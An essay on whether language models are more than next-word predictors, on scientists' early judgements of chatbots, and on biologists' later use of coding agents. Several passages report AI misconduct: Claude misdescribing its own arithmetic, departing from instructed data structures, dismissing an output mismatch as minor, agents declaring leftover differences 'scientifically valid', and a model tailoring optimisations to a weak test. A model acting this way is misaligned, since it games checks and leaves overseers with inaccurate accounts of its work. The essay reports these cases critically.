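However, Alexander's argument applies as well to the software that suggests words on a phone keyboard as it does to Claude. Both learned by prediction, but the keyboard software cannot prove theorems, so we cannot use the argument to tell which predictors have developed useful procedures. The comparison with people is also loose. Alexander calls it close but not exact, and grants that differences between the algorithms might be important. One difference is that a child can test a prediction by touching the stove, while a model in pretraining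 reads fixed text. The amount of text also differs. If people learn to speak from a billion words and models need trillions, the two probably do not learn in quite the same way.

### Training for results

Kelsey Piper replies in The Argument that the phrase is out of date because post-training gives the models a different target. She also points out that a chatbot will write grammatical but very surprising text on request, which she argues it couldn't do if it could only produce the likeliest continuation. She concludes that prediction is an ability the model has, and can even use in reverse, rather than what the model is.

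This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because a strange sentence is the likely continuation of a request for one, and a good enough pure predictor would supply it. Piper's better evidence is that GPT-2 treated the instruction "answer in iambic pentameter" as more text to continue, while a post-trained model tried to follow it.

Sceptics answer that all this consists of layers on top of a predictor. The reader who defended the phrase in the comments added that the hidden instructions companies put before a user's question serve the same purpose as post-training, and that the illusion of a mind ends once someone gets the model to ignore its restrictions. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, agreed with the sceptics on one point, that chatbots trained on human ratings get their knowledge from predicting text. In the 2023 interview, he said that the second stage of training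 does not teach the network new knowledge but communicates "what it is that we want it to be".

DeepSeek trained its model by rewarding correct answers, which it scored in groups of 16. If every answer in a group is wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will produce at least one right answer in about 15% of groups. With a 0.01% chance, that happens in fewer than one group in 600. So the sceptics are right that pretraining must first give the model some chance of success. But learning to solve problems at one level of difficulty makes harder ones solvable, and the solutions that training then reinforces need not resemble anything people wrote. Such training raised the DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics exam fivefold, so we can't infer much about that score from the fact that the model is built on a next-word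 predictor.

### A board inside a network

Researchers can directly investigate whether predictors contain anything beyond statistics about words. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, wrote in 2023 that they were "incapable of understanding due to their lack of generative world models" (quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*). A world model here is an internal representation of whatever produces the text, such as the state of a game that someone is describing move by move.

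*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello for this reason. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps between two of the player's own. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc, so working out which moves are legal requires knowing who holds which squares. The researchers trained a small GPT-type network on 20 million games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a sequence of tokens such as A4, one for each move. The researchers gave the network no board, no rules and no information about which squares were adjacent. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards.

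The network had not memorised the games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues chose one and trained a second copy of the network without any game that began with it. The rate of illegal moves rose only to 0.02%.

The researchers tested whether the network kept track of the board by using a probe, a small separate network that takes the first network's internal numbers and predicts whether a given square is empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong for 1.7% of squares. A powerful enough probe might work out the board on its own, so the researchers also trained probes on a network with random settings. Those probes were wrong about 26% of the time, which suggests that the information came from what the trained network had learned.

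But a network might store the board without using it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's internal numbers partway through a calculation until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the calculation finish. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 cases, compared with 2.68 when they left the network alone. The average was 0.06 when they repeated the test with 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. Those positions cannot have appeared in training, so the network must have computed the legal moves from the altered board.

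Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the code was simpler than it had seemed. Li and colleagues had failed to read the board with a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums. Nanda and colleagues used one to tell whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. The probe then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, and adding a fixed set of numbers to the network's internal values was enough to flip a disc in its representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, however, the network often computed the legal moves before the full board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so it may have learned some rules of thumb. Altering the board representation still changed its predictions in these endgames,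 so it seems to use both the board and rules of thumb.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, worried that probes can pick up spurious correlations. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that the internal representations of different models matched closely. They regard this as a counterexample to Bender and Koller. But the models were much worse at predicting two moves in a row. After training on all the available games between human players, the models trained only on Othello got 4% to 6% of single moves wrong and 22% to 28% of pairs. The error rate for pairs is more than twice what it would be if errors on the two moves were independent, which gives some support to LeCun's worry that errors build up.

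The experiments refute the general claim that training on the next token can produce only surface statistics. Such training can also produce a representation of the hidden situation, and that representation can control the output. It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary language. The moves of an Othello game determine the board exactly, and the network had millions of error-free games to learn from, whereas a doctor's notes leave out most of what is true of the patient and contain some errors. The experiments also cannot settle whether a model understands in Bender and Koller's sense, which is about working out what a speaker intends, because nobody intends anything by a random Othello move.

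### A rhyme before the line

In 2025 Anthropic reported evidence from a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with a line ending in "a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought and chose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

They tested this by breaking the network's activity down into "features", patterns that each tend to go with one recognisable idea. At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to write a different line that led up to "habit". They also inserted either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems. In 70% of cases the line ended with that word, and the model usually built a sentence that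 made some sense of it. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model does not always plan.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* gives a smaller example. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", it must already have settled on a word that begins with a vowel. Ordinary prediction therefore rewards looking at least one word ahead, even though the model produces one token at a time.

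The result does not hold for every model. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated the experiment on two small open models with one and two billion parameters. Inserting the rhyme "around" raised its probability from almost nothing to 46%, but only at the last token before the rhyming word. Inserting it at the line break had no effect. These models apparently chose the rhyme only when they reached it, as Anthropic's researchers had first expected of Claude. But *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planned rhymes in 23 open models, the smallest of which also had about one billion parameters. The two papers used different methods, so it remains uncertain how large a model has to be to plan a rhyme.

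Learned structure of this kind need not resemble human thought, and a model's account of it can be wrong. Anthropic's researchers also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum roughly while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Alexander suggests that, at the level of procedures, both people and models do sums by carrying the one, but the network did not do so here. People who accept this trace could still disagree about whether Claude understands addition. Some would say that having a reliable method of its own is enough, and others would say that it must also be able to report that method.

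### Predicting failure at a particular task

The two sides agree on much about how the models work, and differ mainly on whether anyone can use the training task to predict what a model will fail to do. Sceptics have tried, but GPT-3 could do the kind of sum that Bender and Koller named in the same year they named it. McCoy and colleagues had more success with the weaker claim that models would do worse on some tasks than on others. Researchers seem able to use the training task to predict where errors are likely to cluster in a given generation of models, but they have not been able to use it to predict where progress will stop.

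The optimists' version has a similar weakness. Neither Hinton nor Sutskever says how well a model has to predict before it can solve a given kind of problem, and it cannot be worked out from the average loss. Two models could have almost the same loss on a library of detective novels even if one works out who did it and the other guesses. Sutskever's forecast shows how little the argument helps with particular tasks. When Patel asked him in 2023 when AI would do most AI research, he expected a descendant of ChatGPT to suggest fruitful ideas. He did not think this would let people "solve problems you couldn't solve before", but models have since settled open problems in mathematics.

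## How scientists first judged chatbots, 2022 to 2024

Scientists were already arguing about language models as research tools when ChatGPT came out. Two weeks earlier, on 15 November 2022, Meta had put online a demo of a model called Galactica. The company said Galactica could summarise academic literature, solve mathematics problems and write encyclopedia articles, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). The team took the demo down on 17 November after an outcry. In a statement quoted in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), the team thanked people for their feedback and said researchers could still ask for the models.

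### Galactica

Meta trained Galactica on 106 billion tokens, most from 48 million scientific papers. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) reported scores that were high for the time. The model got 68.2% on a test of recalling equations, compared with 49.0% for GPT-3. On a benchmark of competition mathematics it scored 20.4%, while Google's PaLM, more than four times its size, scored 8.8%. To test whether the model could supply references, the group took 1,869 passages from papers outside the training data, cut each one off just before a citation, and had the model name the cited work. It was right 36.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best of three search methods.

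That 36.6% accuracy explains much of what happened next. It is impressive for guessing which paper an author had in mind, but a model that is wrong almost two times in three is useless as a source of references without checking. Galactica's mistakes were also worse than a search engine's, because a search engine can only return papers in its index, whereas Galactica wrote out a title and an author's name token by token, and nothing ensured that the paper existed. Taylor and colleagues knew that the output needed checking and listed this as future work. They also mentioned using Galactica to help write their paper, partly by having it recommend missing citations.

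Scientists who tried the demo soon found errors. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, saw it cite papers that did not exist, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible* reported that some of these fake papers were attributed to real researchers. Gary Marcus estimated that 85% of an encyclopedia article about him was false. A CNET journalist, in a report reposted by World Culture Pictorial, described badly wrong lecture notes on bone biology and an answer implying that one plus two is not three. A search for "AIDS" returned nothing, probably because of an automatic filter.

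This was partly because Galactica was close to a purely pretrained model. Meta had mixed worked questions and answers into the training text but, unlike OpenAI with ChatGPT, had not then trained the model on human ratings. A year later Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, wrote that an overstretched team of eight had released "a base model without checks" (quoted in Willison, 2023). Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat that people had expected a product when Galactica was a research project, and that it made things up less often than other models. Both were explaining their own side's failure in hindsight. On a truthfulness test in the original paper, Galactica scored 26% and two general models of the time scored 21% and 19%, which gives Pineau's comparison some support, but all three scores are low.

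The critics had different objections. Black had tried the model and found the output wrong. Black's complaint about false references could be fixed by making the references accurate. Emily Bender, co-author of the octopus test, objected in principle. She wrote that language models have no access to truth, or to any information beyond "the distribution of word forms in their training data". Her objection would have held even if every reference had been correct, and it applied just as much to any later model trained on text.

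Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, defended Galactica as a convenience, like driving assistance in a car. Six months later he predicted that models of this kind would not be used for long. A researcher could evidently think such models useful for writing papers while rejecting them as a route to intelligence. The Decoder pointed out that if Galactica disappeared, researchers might turn to general models that were even less accurate.

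### Short programs and wrong gene names

Computational biologists had a good way to test ChatGPT, because much of their work is writing short programs whose output can be marked right or wrong. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to solve programming exercises*, Piccolo, Denny and colleagues (2023) used 184 Python exercises from an introductory bioinformatics course at Brigham Young University. The instructors' solutions were typically about six lines long, and just over half of the exercises had a biological setting. All but six of the exercises had apparently never been public, so the answers were probably not in ChatGPT's training data.

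The researchers pasted each exercise into ChatGPT and ran the resulting program through the course's automatic grader, which required an exact match with the expected output. If the program failed, they described the problem in ordinary language, as a novice would, and let ChatGPT try again, for up to ten attempts in total. The January 2023 version solved 139 exercises (75.5%) on the first attempt and 179 (97.3%) within seven. One of the five it never solved was the last exercise of the course, which had taken the instructors 61 lines of code. Another program failed only in a borderline case. Google's chatbot Bard did worse on the 66 exercises the researchers gave it, solving 33 on the first attempt and 45 within ten.

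The figure of 97.3% depends on the grader. A researcher analysing new data does not have the right output to compare with, and a program can run without an error message and still calculate the wrong thing. ChatGPT also could not run its own programs, so a person had to give it every error message. In this study, that person was an instructor with 25 years of programming experience. Piccolo and colleagues raised these points themselves. They had posted a first version of the paper in March 2023 under the title *Many bioinformatics programming tasks can be automated with ChatGPT* (2023), and chose a more cautious title for the journal.

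Others found much the same. *Bioinformatics and biomedical informatics with ChatGPT*, a review of the chatbot's first year, describes ChatGPT as excellent at writing short scripts that call existing functions but limited at longer programs. The same request could also produce different code in different sessions, which makes an analysis harder to reproduce. In *Empowering beginners in bioinformatics with ChatGPT*, Shue, Liu and colleagues (2023) thought it was good enough for teaching if students learned to refine their instructions over several rounds.

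Language models did much worse on questions about genes. In *GeneTuring tests GPT models in genomics*, Hou and Ji (2023) compiled 12 sets of 50 questions and scored 10,800 answers from six models by hand. The table gives the scores that Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported in *GeneGPT* for nine of these sets, where 1 means that every answer was right. New Bing was Microsoft's chatbot, which searched the web before it answered, and GeneGPT was Jin and colleagues' own system.

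| Question | ChatGPT | New Bing | GeneGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official name of a gene, given another name | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Name of a gene, given its database identifier | 0.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Chromosome on which a gene lies | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Chromosome on which a DNA variant lies | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Gene associated with a DNA variant | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Genes associated with a disease | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
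| Whether a gene codes for a protein | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Place of a DNA sequence in the human genome | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Species from which a DNA sequence comes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.83 |

ChatGPT did best on questions about what genes do, which biologists describe in ordinary prose. On one of these questions, whether a gene codes for a protein, it scored only 0.54, about the same as a coin toss if half the answers are yes. It did worst on identifiers and raw sequences. An identifier is essentially a serial number, so a model that has not memorised it cannot work out the gene from other information.

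GeneGPT improved on GPT-3 by looking answers up, not by using a better language model. Jin and colleagues used Codex, a relative of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on program code, and put two worked examples of database requests into its prompt. Codex could then query the US National Center for Biotechnology Information before it answered, an early, simple version of the loop that agents use. GPT-3 had scored 0.00 on gene identifiers, and GeneGPT scored 1.00. The comparison favors GeneGPT, since both examples came from tasks in the test and Jin and colleagues had picked the nine question sets that these databases cover. But biologists look identifiers up too, so ChatGPT's low scores mostly showed that it was the wrong tool for such questions when it worked from memory.

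Newer models had the same weakness. *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring* (Shang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) enlarged the test to 1,600 questions. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, got 99% of the identifier questions wrong without web access and 99% right with it. Models often replied that they could not place a DNA sequence, but when they could not answer an identifier question, they usually gave a confident wrong answer. This second failure is worse for biologists, because a false gene name can lead a laboratory to study the wrong gene.

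Chatbots did better on questions closer to what people write about. For *Analysis of large-language model versus human performance for genetics questions*, published in January 2023, Duong and Solomon compared ChatGPT with 13,636 human responses to genetics questions on social media. They found no significant difference overall, although social media users are not a demanding standard. GPT-4 later identified the common function of curated sets of genes with 73% accuracy, according to Progress Educational Trust's *AI may speed up functional genomics research*. Biologists could therefore have reached opposite opinions of the same chatbot, depending on whether they asked for a ten-line script or a gene's identifier.

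All these scores come from models that their developers have since replaced several times. They are useful here only because they show what evidence scientists had when they formed their first opinions.

### Bergstrom, West and "bullshit"

Carl Bergstrom, a University of Washington biologist who studies how information spreads, called Galactica a "random bullshit generator" in November 2022. In April 2023, he and the biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu published an opinion piece in Undark, *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023). They wanted a more accurate term than "hallucination", which was by then the usual name for false statements in a model's output. Bergstrom also made a course with his colleague Jevin West called *Modern-Day Oracles or Bullshit Machines?*

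In philosophy, "bullshit" has a fairly precise meaning that comes from Harry Frankfurt. Unlike a liar, who knows the truth and hides it, a bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true. A bullshitter can still be right most of the time, so higher test scores do not refute the charge that chatbots bullshit. A change in training could weaken that charge. Developers reward reasoning models for correct answers, so truth affects what the models learn to write, at least where a program can check it.

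Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "bullshit" along with "hallucination" and "confabulation". They argue that these words, which all come from descriptions of human minds, don't help anyone understand why a chatbot gets a fact wrong. GeneTuring supports their argument to some extent, since the model's lack of access to the database explains the false gene names better than any of the three words does.

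### Four positions on using the models in science

Bergstrom and West, together with Bender, gave their reasons in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), an article in which four groups of scientists debated the question. The journal PNAS published it in January 2025, but Binz and colleagues had submitted it in February 2024, so the opinions mostly concern GPT-4 and other models of that time and predate reasoning models.

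Eric Schulz and five colleagues compared working with an LLM to working with a research assistant or doctoral student, who knows a lot but makes mistakes that someone has to catch. They reported that LLMs had improved writing and programming in their own laboratories. They also cited a study in which GPT-4 reviewed researchers' papers, and 57.4% of the researchers found the review helpful or very helpful. One of their worries was that companies change their models without notice. Such a change was probably why the group could not reproduce its own earlier results while revising a paper.

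Bender, Bergstrom and West wrote that LLMs are "simply models of word form distributions extracted from text". They granted that such models may be adequate for checking grammar, transcribing speech and translating, which they took to include writing code. For most other work, they expected small, single-purpose models to be more accurate and easier to understand. Their most specific objection was to using LLMs for literature reviews. They argued that an LLM writes a claim and then predicts which citation would go with similar text, whereas a scholar reads a paper and then reports what it found. This describes Galactica and chatbots working from memory well, but not systems that retrieve papers first and write from them. Those systems can still misreport what they retrieved.

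Schulz's group replied that the phrase "word form distributions" left out post-training, without which the models' output was "rather uninspiring". Both groups thought science needed no new rules, but for opposite reasons. Schulz and colleagues thought the existing rules allowed scientists to use LLMs as long as authors checked the output and took responsibility for it. GPT-4 had written the first draft of their own contribution from meeting notes. Bender, Bergstrom and West thought the existing rules already prohibited most such uses. They gave machine-written first drafts as an example, because nobody can tell where the text came from and it may be plagiarised.

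Marco Marelli and five colleagues took a middle position. They expected the models to be largely beneficial, for instance to scientists who are not native speakers of English, and preferred general principles to strict regulation. They said authors should report which model they used and how, publish their prompts where possible, and take responsibility for every statement. They warned that checking the output might take as much time as the model saved. Bender, Bergstrom and West added that no published study had yet measured how much work this checking takes or how well researchers do it.

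Matthew Botvinick of Google DeepMind and Samuel Gershman of Harvard said that even if machines could do all of science, people should keep the jobs of choosing which problems to study and understanding the answers. Schulz's group disagreed about the choice of problems and saw no reason to refuse help from a system that had proved good at picking fruitful topics.

### Objections that a better model could answer

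Botvinick and Gershman's position does not depend on what the models can do, so tests of ability are not evidence for or against it. The same is nearly true of Bender's claim that language models have access only to word forms. But Bender, Bergstrom and West also predicted in their article that LLMs were "unlikely to outperform alternative technologies" at searching the literature, doing research or communicating it. Better models can prove that prediction wrong, even if the three keep their view of what the models are. The prediction has already held up badly in mathematics, where general-purpose models have since settled open problems.

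Bergstrom and Marcus each made both kinds of objection. Bergstrom condemned Galactica's output and also signed the statement about word forms. Marcus had counted the errors in an article about himself, and the following year he wrote that LLMs could not understand because they lacked world models. He also said that a decent AI system could have checked such an article online, which Galactica could not do. Later chatbots could check facts online, and GPT-4o's results on gene identifiers show how much difference this made.

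Marelli's group based their objections mainly on experience. They pointed out that chatbots invented references and did poorly on logic, but added that the situation was changing rapidly. In a similar example from the introduction to the PNAS article, the best models of the time failed to multiply two four-digit numbers when asked directly, though they could write a program to do it. The computational biologist Rob Patro, who later changed his mind (see the next section), also based his initial view on his own trials.

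A more accurate model would resolve only part of Black's objection to Galactica. He complained that it gave false references, but he also feared that realistic errors would slip into scientific papers unnoticed. A model that invents one reference in a hundred could be more dangerous in this respect than one that is wrong most of the time, because people who rarely find mistakes tend to stop checking.

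## Why computational biologists changed their minds in 2025 and 2026

Rob Patro, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland, develops programs that other laboratories use to process sequencing data. By his own account he was an outspoken sceptic of AI-assisted coding, largely because of his own experience with it. When he gave early chatbots the programming projects from his courses, they either failed or produced work that he hoped an undergraduate would be embarrassed by. In February 2026 he described his change of mind in COMBINE-lab's *The skeptic's guide to generative AI assisted coding*. He still thinks he judged the early models correctly, but he found the newer ones entirely different.

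### A project that had waited two years

Patro began with small jobs. One of his group's tools, mim, speeds up the reading of compressed sequencing files, and he wanted to translate its main part from C++ into Rust, which he prefers to write and maintain. He uploaded the old code to the free version of Claude and explained each problem as it came up. Within a day he had a working version, which he thinks would have taken him a few days by hand. Then he used GitHub's Copilot, on a plan that costs $10 a month, to add a long-postponed feature to a tool called Cuttlefish that made its slowest step about five times faster for collections of short sequences. Copilot also introduced a bug into multithreaded code. Patro saw the cause immediately, and his own fix was better than Copilot's.

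The next job, a Rust version of SSHash, was much larger. Patro's collaborator Giulio Ermanno Pibiri designed SSHash, which indexes k-mers, the overlapping strings of k letters in a DNA sequence. (The 3-mers of ACGTA are ACG, CGT and GTA.) Programs look up the k-mers of a newly sequenced fragment to find where in a genome it could have come from. About two years earlier, Patro had asked a doctoral student to write the Rust version. The student made good progress but never finished, because the work was not part of the dissertation.

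This time Patro gave the agent all the C++ code and a description of what the Rust version had to do. Claude wrote a phased plan with a correctness test for each phase, and carried it out in about two days while Patro supervised, sometimes between meetings. The Rust version did the same things as the original and ran at about the same speed.

SSHash stores long sorted lists of numbers in a compact form called Elias–Fano coding. In one bad lapse, Claude replaced such a list with an ordinary one, which the program had to search by repeated halving. For 100 million positions in a sequence of 3 billion letters, that change increases storage from about 7 bits per position to 64. The answers would still have been right, so a test that compared only answers would have missed the change, but Patro was watching and caught it. Claude also devised a different encoding for one part of the index, although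 Patro had repeatedly told it to copy the original's data structures. The new encoding performed about as well as the original, and he kept that version in a separate branch of the code.

The job was easier than the two years suggest. Patro thinks he could have written the Rust version himself in about a month of full-time coding, but a professor doesn't get that kind of time. Existing Rust libraries also supplied some of the most difficult components.

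Patro then paid for Claude Code and used it to translate piscem, his group's C++ program, into Rust. Piscem maps reads, the short sequences that a sequencing machine produces, to their likely origin. It handles several kinds of experiment and contains many special optimisations. The translation took about a day and a half. On his test data, the Rust version agreed with the C++ version on every read for every type of experiment, and it ran slightly faster.

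Shortly before that point, the two programs had differed on a single read, which the C++ version mapped and the Rust version did not. Claude suggested that the difference was very minor, and would not have looked into it further if Patro had agreed. Patro insisted on an explanation, and Claude traced the difference to an old bug in the C++ code. A computer can store each DNA letter in two bits, so a string of 31 letters takes 62 bits of a 64-bit number. In a very rare case, the C++ program's arithmetic on that number overflowed. Claude offered to reproduce the bug in Rust so that the outputs would match perfectly, but Patro corrected the C++ code instead.

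### A statistics package in a week

In a similar project the same month, Lior Pachter, a computational biologist at the California Institute of Technology, used AI agents to port edgeR, a statistics package of 14,808 lines in 136 files, from R to Python in about a week. According to the notes for the new package, edgePython, Claude and OpenAI's Codex wrote most of the code and Pachter directed the project. An earlier Python port, InMoose's *edgepy*, covers only some of edgeR's functions. Pachter did not present himself as a former sceptic, so his case is evidence of what agents could do by early 2026, not of a change in opinion.

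Biologists use edgeR to find genes whose activity differs between groups, such as treated and untreated cells. The data are counts of RNA fragments for each gene. Counts differ between animals by more than random sampling would produce, so edgeR assumes that a gene with an average count of μ has

variance = μ + φμ²

where φ, the dispersion, measures the extra variation. With μ = 100 and φ = 0.04, the variance is 500 and the standard deviation about 22. If a port lost the second term, the standard deviation would be 10. A difference of 30 between two samples would then look like three standard deviations instead of 1.3, and the program would report many genes that do not really differ. It would do so without an error message. For this reason a port of a statistics package needs a comparison with the original, and edgePython includes a notebook that runs both packages side by side on the same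 data. Another notebook applies the package to single cells from ten jellyfish, some fed and some starved.

### Run, compare, try again

In the 2023 bioinformatics tests, a person had to run each program and tell ChatGPT what had gone wrong. A coding agent does this itself. While translating piscem, Claude Code wrote a program to compare the output files of the original and the translation. When the files differed, it added instructions to print intermediate results. It then read those results, changed the code and ran everything again.

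A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and the agent gets each step right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Without checking, it almost never completes the job correctly. If a test catches every failure and the agent has up to six tries at each step, it succeeds about 93% of the time. But the result depends heavily on the test's accuracy. If the test passes 1% of wrong attempts and the agent can try as often as it likes, it always finishes, and about 35% of the finished programs contain at least one hidden error.

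Existing software provides an unusually good test for a rewrite, because it gives the expected output for any input. Phil Ewels, of the bioinformatics company Seqera, had never written Rust when he asked an agent in February 2026 to translate a quality-control tool for RNA data into it (Ewels 2026, *rewrites.bio*). Within an hour, the new version produced matching output. By the end of the weekend, he had a trial version of RustQC, a single program that does the work of 15 separate steps. On a dataset of 186 million reads, it took 15 minutes instead of more than 15 hours.

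Making the outputs match in all the unusual cases took another month after that weekend, Ewels adds in Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues' *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a July 2026 collection of eight case studies led by OpenAI staff. The agent had nearly always identified the remaining differences, but it tended to label them "scientifically valid" and stop. Ewels did not read the code line by line. He compared its outputs with those of the original tools and never let the model decide whether its own output was correct.

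Another project in the collection shows how the loop can get stuck. STAR, a widely used program for aligning RNA reads to a genome, no longer had active maintainers, so James Ferguson, Patro and others rewrote its more than 20,000 lines in Rust. The agents stopped making progress at about 90% agreement with the original. Several bugs overlapped, and correcting any one of them made the test results worse, so the agent undid its own correct fixes. Ferguson's team had to accept worse scores for a while. They also let the agent add print instructions to the original program, so that it could trace single reads through both versions and find where they diverged. Agreement then rose above 99.8% on 10,000 yeast reads. A trial in a complete analysis workflow still turned up further errors, including one that doubled the reported average quality of the data.

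Agents also exploit weak tests. Suyash Shringarpure of OpenAI asked a model to speed up hifiasm, a program that assembles genomes. Its early proposals cut rounds of error correction or fixed the size of data structures to suit the small test dataset. After Shringarpure gave it better instructions and measurements of where the program spent its time, the model reduced the running time by 25% on simulated data and 15% on real human data.

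### Where no finished program gives the answer

In the same collection, Andrew Bai and Andrew Ho describe having GPT-5.2 rewrite bayesm, an R package for statistical models of consumer choice. They often only had to type "continue", and the rewritten functions matched the originals within the tolerance they had set and ran at least twice as fast. They then asked for methods that the original package did not have, and the first versions gave plausible but wrong results. For one statistical model, neither of two new sampling methods settled on a stable answer, although the old method did. Bai and Ho found the defects only through further tests, including tests on simulated data for which they knew the true values.

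*ReproBAIT*, a test from October 2026, found something similar when agents tried to rebuild specialised AI tools for biology from limited information. It reports considerable success with one protein tool. With a more complex one, some attempts scored highly on a standard measure of whether the designs were feasible, but the rebuilt tools did not serve the original's purpose.

*BioAgent Bench* (2026) points out that bioinformatics analyses often have a range of plausible outputs rather than a single right answer, and that the settings chosen at an early stage can drastically change the final result. An agent can still check that each program runs, but this is weak evidence that the biological conclusion is right.

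Testing a new hypothesis usually requires an experiment. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that agents succeed at coding partly because a computer can usually check code automatically. It also argues that agents have made ideas easy to generate, but that testing them is still slow because cells need time to grow. Patro's and Pachter's cases show that agents can do long and intricate technical work to a known standard, but they are weak evidence that agents can discover new biology, because in both cases someone had already made the scientific decisions behind the original program.

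But fast trials can help a person invent something. Ferguson was writing a library to decompress signals from a type of DNA sequencer. One of the three steps computes a running total, so each value has to wait for the one before. The agents' answers presented the resulting speed limit as unbeatable. Because an agent could build and test a new version in about an hour, Ferguson could try many unpromising ideas, and eventually noticed that the other two steps could run during the waiting time. The combined method ran about 1.5 times as fast as doing the steps separately.

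### Nine projects for a doctoral student

The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev tested agents on work between translation and discovery, and reported the results in June 2026 in The Infinitesimal's *Thoughts on AI in academia*. Gusev keeps a list of ideas for rotation projects, the short trial projects that American doctoral students do before joining a laboratory. He turned nine of them into prompts and gave each to Codex, running GPT-5.5, and to Claude Opus 4.7. The models took an average of about 15 minutes per task. The 18 outputs cost about $60 in total, including the models' evaluations of them.

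One prompt asked the models to extend an existing method that estimates how much of the inherited risk of a disease acts through gene activity. The extended method had to estimate how many genes are involved. Gusev specified the inputs and the quantity he wanted, but not how to calculate it. He also asked for simulated data, some with a few influential genes and some with many weak ones. No earlier program makes this estimate, but the true number is known in a simulation, so an agent can check whether its own estimate is too high or too low.

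Gusev judged that every output would have impressed him if a graduate student had produced it after one or two months of full-time work. In two of the 18, the model used an existing technique that he had not thought of and that worked very well. He compared these two to suggestions from a competent collaborator rather than insights from a brilliant one.

Gusev also read how the models had reached their results, and found many mistakes. For example, the models repeatedly made up an incorrect option for a common program they had been using for hours. But they noticed the failure, tried something else and carried on. He thinks this persistence is enough to explain how models that make such basic errors can produce sophisticated work.

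He criticized the models for tending to use simple estimators instead of full statistical derivations, and for sometimes taking shortcuts that departed fundamentally from the request. He found none of the solutions particularly creative or elegant. The code and documentation were so verbose that he needed several weeks to read and evaluate what the models had written in a few hours. When he asked what to do next, they mostly proposed applying the same method to other data or recombining existing ideas. A model also starts each session with the same knowledge as before, whereas a student can use what they learned in a rotation to find a new problem.

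Gusev could not rely on the models to evaluate the work either. When he had Codex and Claude compare their outputs for each project, Codex chose its own in seven of nine cases and Claude chose its own in eight, so their choices differed in at least six. In a separate ranking, two nearly identical solutions to one problem placed first and last.

One reader objected to Gusev's description of the results as PhD-level, arguing that the work at that level was writing the prompts and judging the answers, which Gusev had done himself. The objection to the label is fair, but it does not weaken the comparison with one or two months of a student's time. That comparison rests on the judgement of one expert who knew he was reading a machine's work.

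Gusev has said how he will judge the models' progress in June 2027. If they produce something better than simple estimators for more of the tasks, he will consider that very useful but conventional progress. If more of their solutions are ones he had not thought of, even four in 18 instead of two, he will take that as evidence of a real shift in how research works. If their code is still unpleasant to read, he will consider that a more fundamental problem. The increase from two to four could happen by luck. Even if the models did not improve and each solution still had a one-in-nine chance of being one he had not thought of, he would see four or more about 13% of the time. Repeating the test with more projects would give a clearer answer.

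Gusev still criticises much of what people say about AI, and denies that the models amount to general intelligence. But he asks sceptics to make better arguments: "One cannot just say 'next token predictor' with an eye-roll".

### Why opinions changed when they did

Patro returned to the models partly because they had improved and partly because, he writes, colleagues and experts he respected, some of them former sceptics, had begun to speak well of them. He names the programmer Jon Gjengset, whose technical judgement he trusts and usually shares. Others describe a similar influence. *Scientific Acceleration with Agentic Coding in 2026*, a post on Blopig, the blog of an Oxford protein informatics group, reports that its author felt far behind after reading what the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had written about coding agents on 26 December 2025.

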